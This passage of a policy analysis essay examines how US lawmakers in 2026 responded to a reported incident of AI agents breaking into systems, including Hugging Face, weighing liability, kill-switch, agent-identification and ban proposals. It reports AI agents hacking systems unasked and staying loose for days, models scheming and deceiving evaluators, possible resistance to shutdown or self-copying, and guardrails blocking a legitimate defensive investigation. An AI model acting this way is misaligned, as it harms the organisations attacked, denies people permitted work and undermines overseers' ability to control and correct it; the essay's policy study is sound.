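Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, said researchers were already seeing "scheming", by which he meant models knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. An agent that lies to a scoring program's owners to protect its score would fit this definition without any ill will, but in ordinary speech a schemer is a villain. Hobbhahn proposed independent tests throughout development, closer monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning readable by people. When a senator asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways humans couldn't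 clearly interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen partly unreadable reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

The hearing also covered misuse. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided a human attacker and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette called for better sharing of information about attacks and pointed out that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

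Some reports did not separate misuse by people from AI agents acting on their own. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* says senators wanted companies to be liable for the "misuse" of their systems, and gives attacks by rogue agents as an example. But if an agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, no user has misused it in the usual sense.

### Making companies pay

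At the hearing, Hawley described his remedy as "if you break it, you pay for it". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that he wanted to hold AI developers to the standards of product liability, the law that lets people sue manufacturers over defective goods. Under that law, a court can find that a lawnmower that injured its owner was badly designed without asking whether it meant harm. Hawley therefore called the machine "rogue" but proposed a legal rule that treats it as a product whose maker is responsible.

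Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when an autonomous system chose the crime. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody there intended it or was careless. A court applying that rule wouldn't need to decide whether the AI was a villain or an indifferent optimizer. Ohm suggested the rule for cases in which agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so it might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

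Two bills followed within about a week. One, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The other, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

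The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's existing law on access to computers. The group asked for a court order, rather than money, to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Liability fits the indifference framing well because it gives the people who set an AI's goal a reason to think harder about what that goal leaves out. It also fits Carro and Lagnado's later experiment, in which people saw a careless developer as a major cause of the harm. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. A developer motivated only by liability would therefore still have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

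Liability does little about minor incidents either. Suppose an agent broke into a railway's booking system without doing much damage, and its developer told nobody for three months. A rule that makes companies pay for damage would cost the developer little. Casar wanted a duty to disclose incidents, which would deal with the delay. Neither rule depends on what the agent was trying to do.

### Kill switches, agent registers and bans

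The proposal closest to the villain framing is the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading AI company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. An article on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), compares the models to caged animals and to criminals, noting that a human who did what the models did would have committed a felony.

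Yet even this bill's requirements apply to companies. In a report from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Moran defends it as a way to keep people able to control what they build, and says AI should continue to advance. The bill would require developers to maintain the technical means of shutting a model down. That may be hard if the model, like Soares's broom, has a reason to interfere with shutdown. The obstacle in July was more basic, since the agents had been loose for days before OpenAI knew there was a problem.

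Other members want weaker or much stronger measures. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, have proposed a bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for identifying every AI agent on an organization's network, checking where it came from and cutting it off. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports that they presented the bill as a response to "rogue" agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Sanders argued that company leaders admit the technology "is escaping their control", according to ABC News.

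Each remedy could help against a hostile machine or an indifferent one, and its main weakness has little to do with motive:

| Remedy | What it depends on | A case in which it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay for damage | The developer can afford the damage and wants to avoid the bill | A disaster too large for anyone to compensate |
| The government orders a shutdown | Somebody notices in time and the switch still works | An agent that has copied itself elsewhere |
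| Experts test models before release | Models behave in tests as they would in use, and the tests are secure | A break-in during the test itself |
| Organizations identify and block agents | Agents can't disguise themselves | An agent using an employee's stolen password |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | Every capable company and country complies | A secret project |

A capable enough villain would exploit these weaknesses on purpose, but so would an indifferent system if doing so served its goal.

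### China and the companies' motives

At the hearing, the main argument against strict rules was that China might not adopt them. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were stuck "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, because she didn't expect China to pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would go without strict rules. He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate freely in an economy it controls so tightly.

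The competition argument is strongest against a pause, which would stop American companies from improving their models, and weaker against a duty to report incidents. It also assumes that the country with the most advanced AI can control it. If the indifference argument is right, an AI that escapes control endangers everyone, including the country that built it. This is partly why Rendall and colleagues oppose a race.

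Ogles and Ramirez raised a narrower worry about the side effects of safeguards. Hugging Face tried to use American models to investigate the attack, but the models' guardrails blocked the work, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A rule that made models refuse more requests could therefore make it harder to defend against rogue agents.

Some Republicans distrusted the people giving the warnings. Prior quotes Troy Downing, a Montana congressman and former research scientist, who said executives "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own companies, and concluded that something else must be going on. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected large firms of wanting regulation to suppress competition. President Trump called the claim that AI threatens humanity "a HOAX".

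Downing's inference is weaker than it looks. An executive who sincerely feared the technology might refuse to stop alone, because rivals would continue, and might ask for rules that bind everyone. One who wanted to burden smaller rivals would ask for the same rules, so we can infer little about motive from the request. The suspicion does help explain why the executives' warnings didn't persuade conservatives in the July dial tests. An account of what the agents did requires less trust in executives, although much of the evidence about the break-in came from OpenAI.

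Some Republicans were dismissive, but Jay Obernolte of California, who chairs the House's AI task force, wanted Congress to act soon, before what he called a "Chernobyl moment". The comparison suits the indifference framing because the reactor had no intent to harm anyone, and people blamed its designers, its operators and the officials who kept its faults secret.

### What officials say in surveys

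Politicians who write letters and hold hearings about AI are unusually interested in it, so surveys give a better idea of what officials in general think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 percent, and among Democrats from 75 to 84 percent, which halved the gap between the parties. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement around the time of the second one. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences on opinion.

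The dangers that most officials expected by 2050 included more surveillance (83 percent), misinformation (69 percent), weaker data security (64 percent) and political polarization (59 percent), but not rebellious machines. People can cause all four by using AI as a tool, so the answers are closer to misuse framing than to the villain or indifference framing of misalignment.

Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about what AI would do but disagreed more about policy. Two officials who see the danger the same way could want different laws because they view government differently. That limits the effect any framing can have, at least among people with firm political loyalties.

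But 52 percent of the local officials surveyed felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30 percent felt adequately informed. Officials who know little about a subject may be more open to whichever explanation they hear first, though the survey didn't test this. The respondents held local office and answered three years before the break-in, so their views may differ from those of Congress in 2026.

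### What public statements can't show

The letters and hearings may not show that a frightening picture of AI produced a political response, because lawmakers' policy goals could have come first and shaped the picture. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Casar was already known for wanting legislation to slow AI down. A politician who has already chosen a remedy will look for an incident that supports it and describe the incident to fit.

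The word "rogue" doesn't predict which remedy a lawmaker will propose either. Lieu used it to argue for a shutdown power, Hawley for liability, and Lawler and Gottheimer for technical standards. The word appeared alongside news of a real attack, so these statements don't show whether lawmakers were reacting to the language or to the event.

The setting also affects what politicians talk about. In a quieter House roundtable, described in an article on Rep. Min's office website, members raised a much wider range of worries, including sexual images of real people and the energy AI uses. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI might stop the American military from using lethal force because it had concluded that doing so was immoral. That fear fits neither the villain framing nor the indifference framing.

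Lawmakers held few votes on AI that their descriptions of the threat could explain. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that senators expected none of the main AI bills to advance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of agreement partly to Trump's opposition to regulation. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak one about the cost of electricity for AI. The elections may affect AI policy more than any description of the threat does. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

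Researchers could test whether framing affects which bills legislative staff recommend by randomly assigning them to read one of three briefings on the same incident. One would describe the AI as hostile, one would describe it as indifferent, and one would give no motive. Researchers could also interview the people who drafted the bills, as Carpenter did with the campaigners, and compare early drafts with later ones. Even a clear effect on staff might not change the law, since party leaders decide which bills reach a vote.
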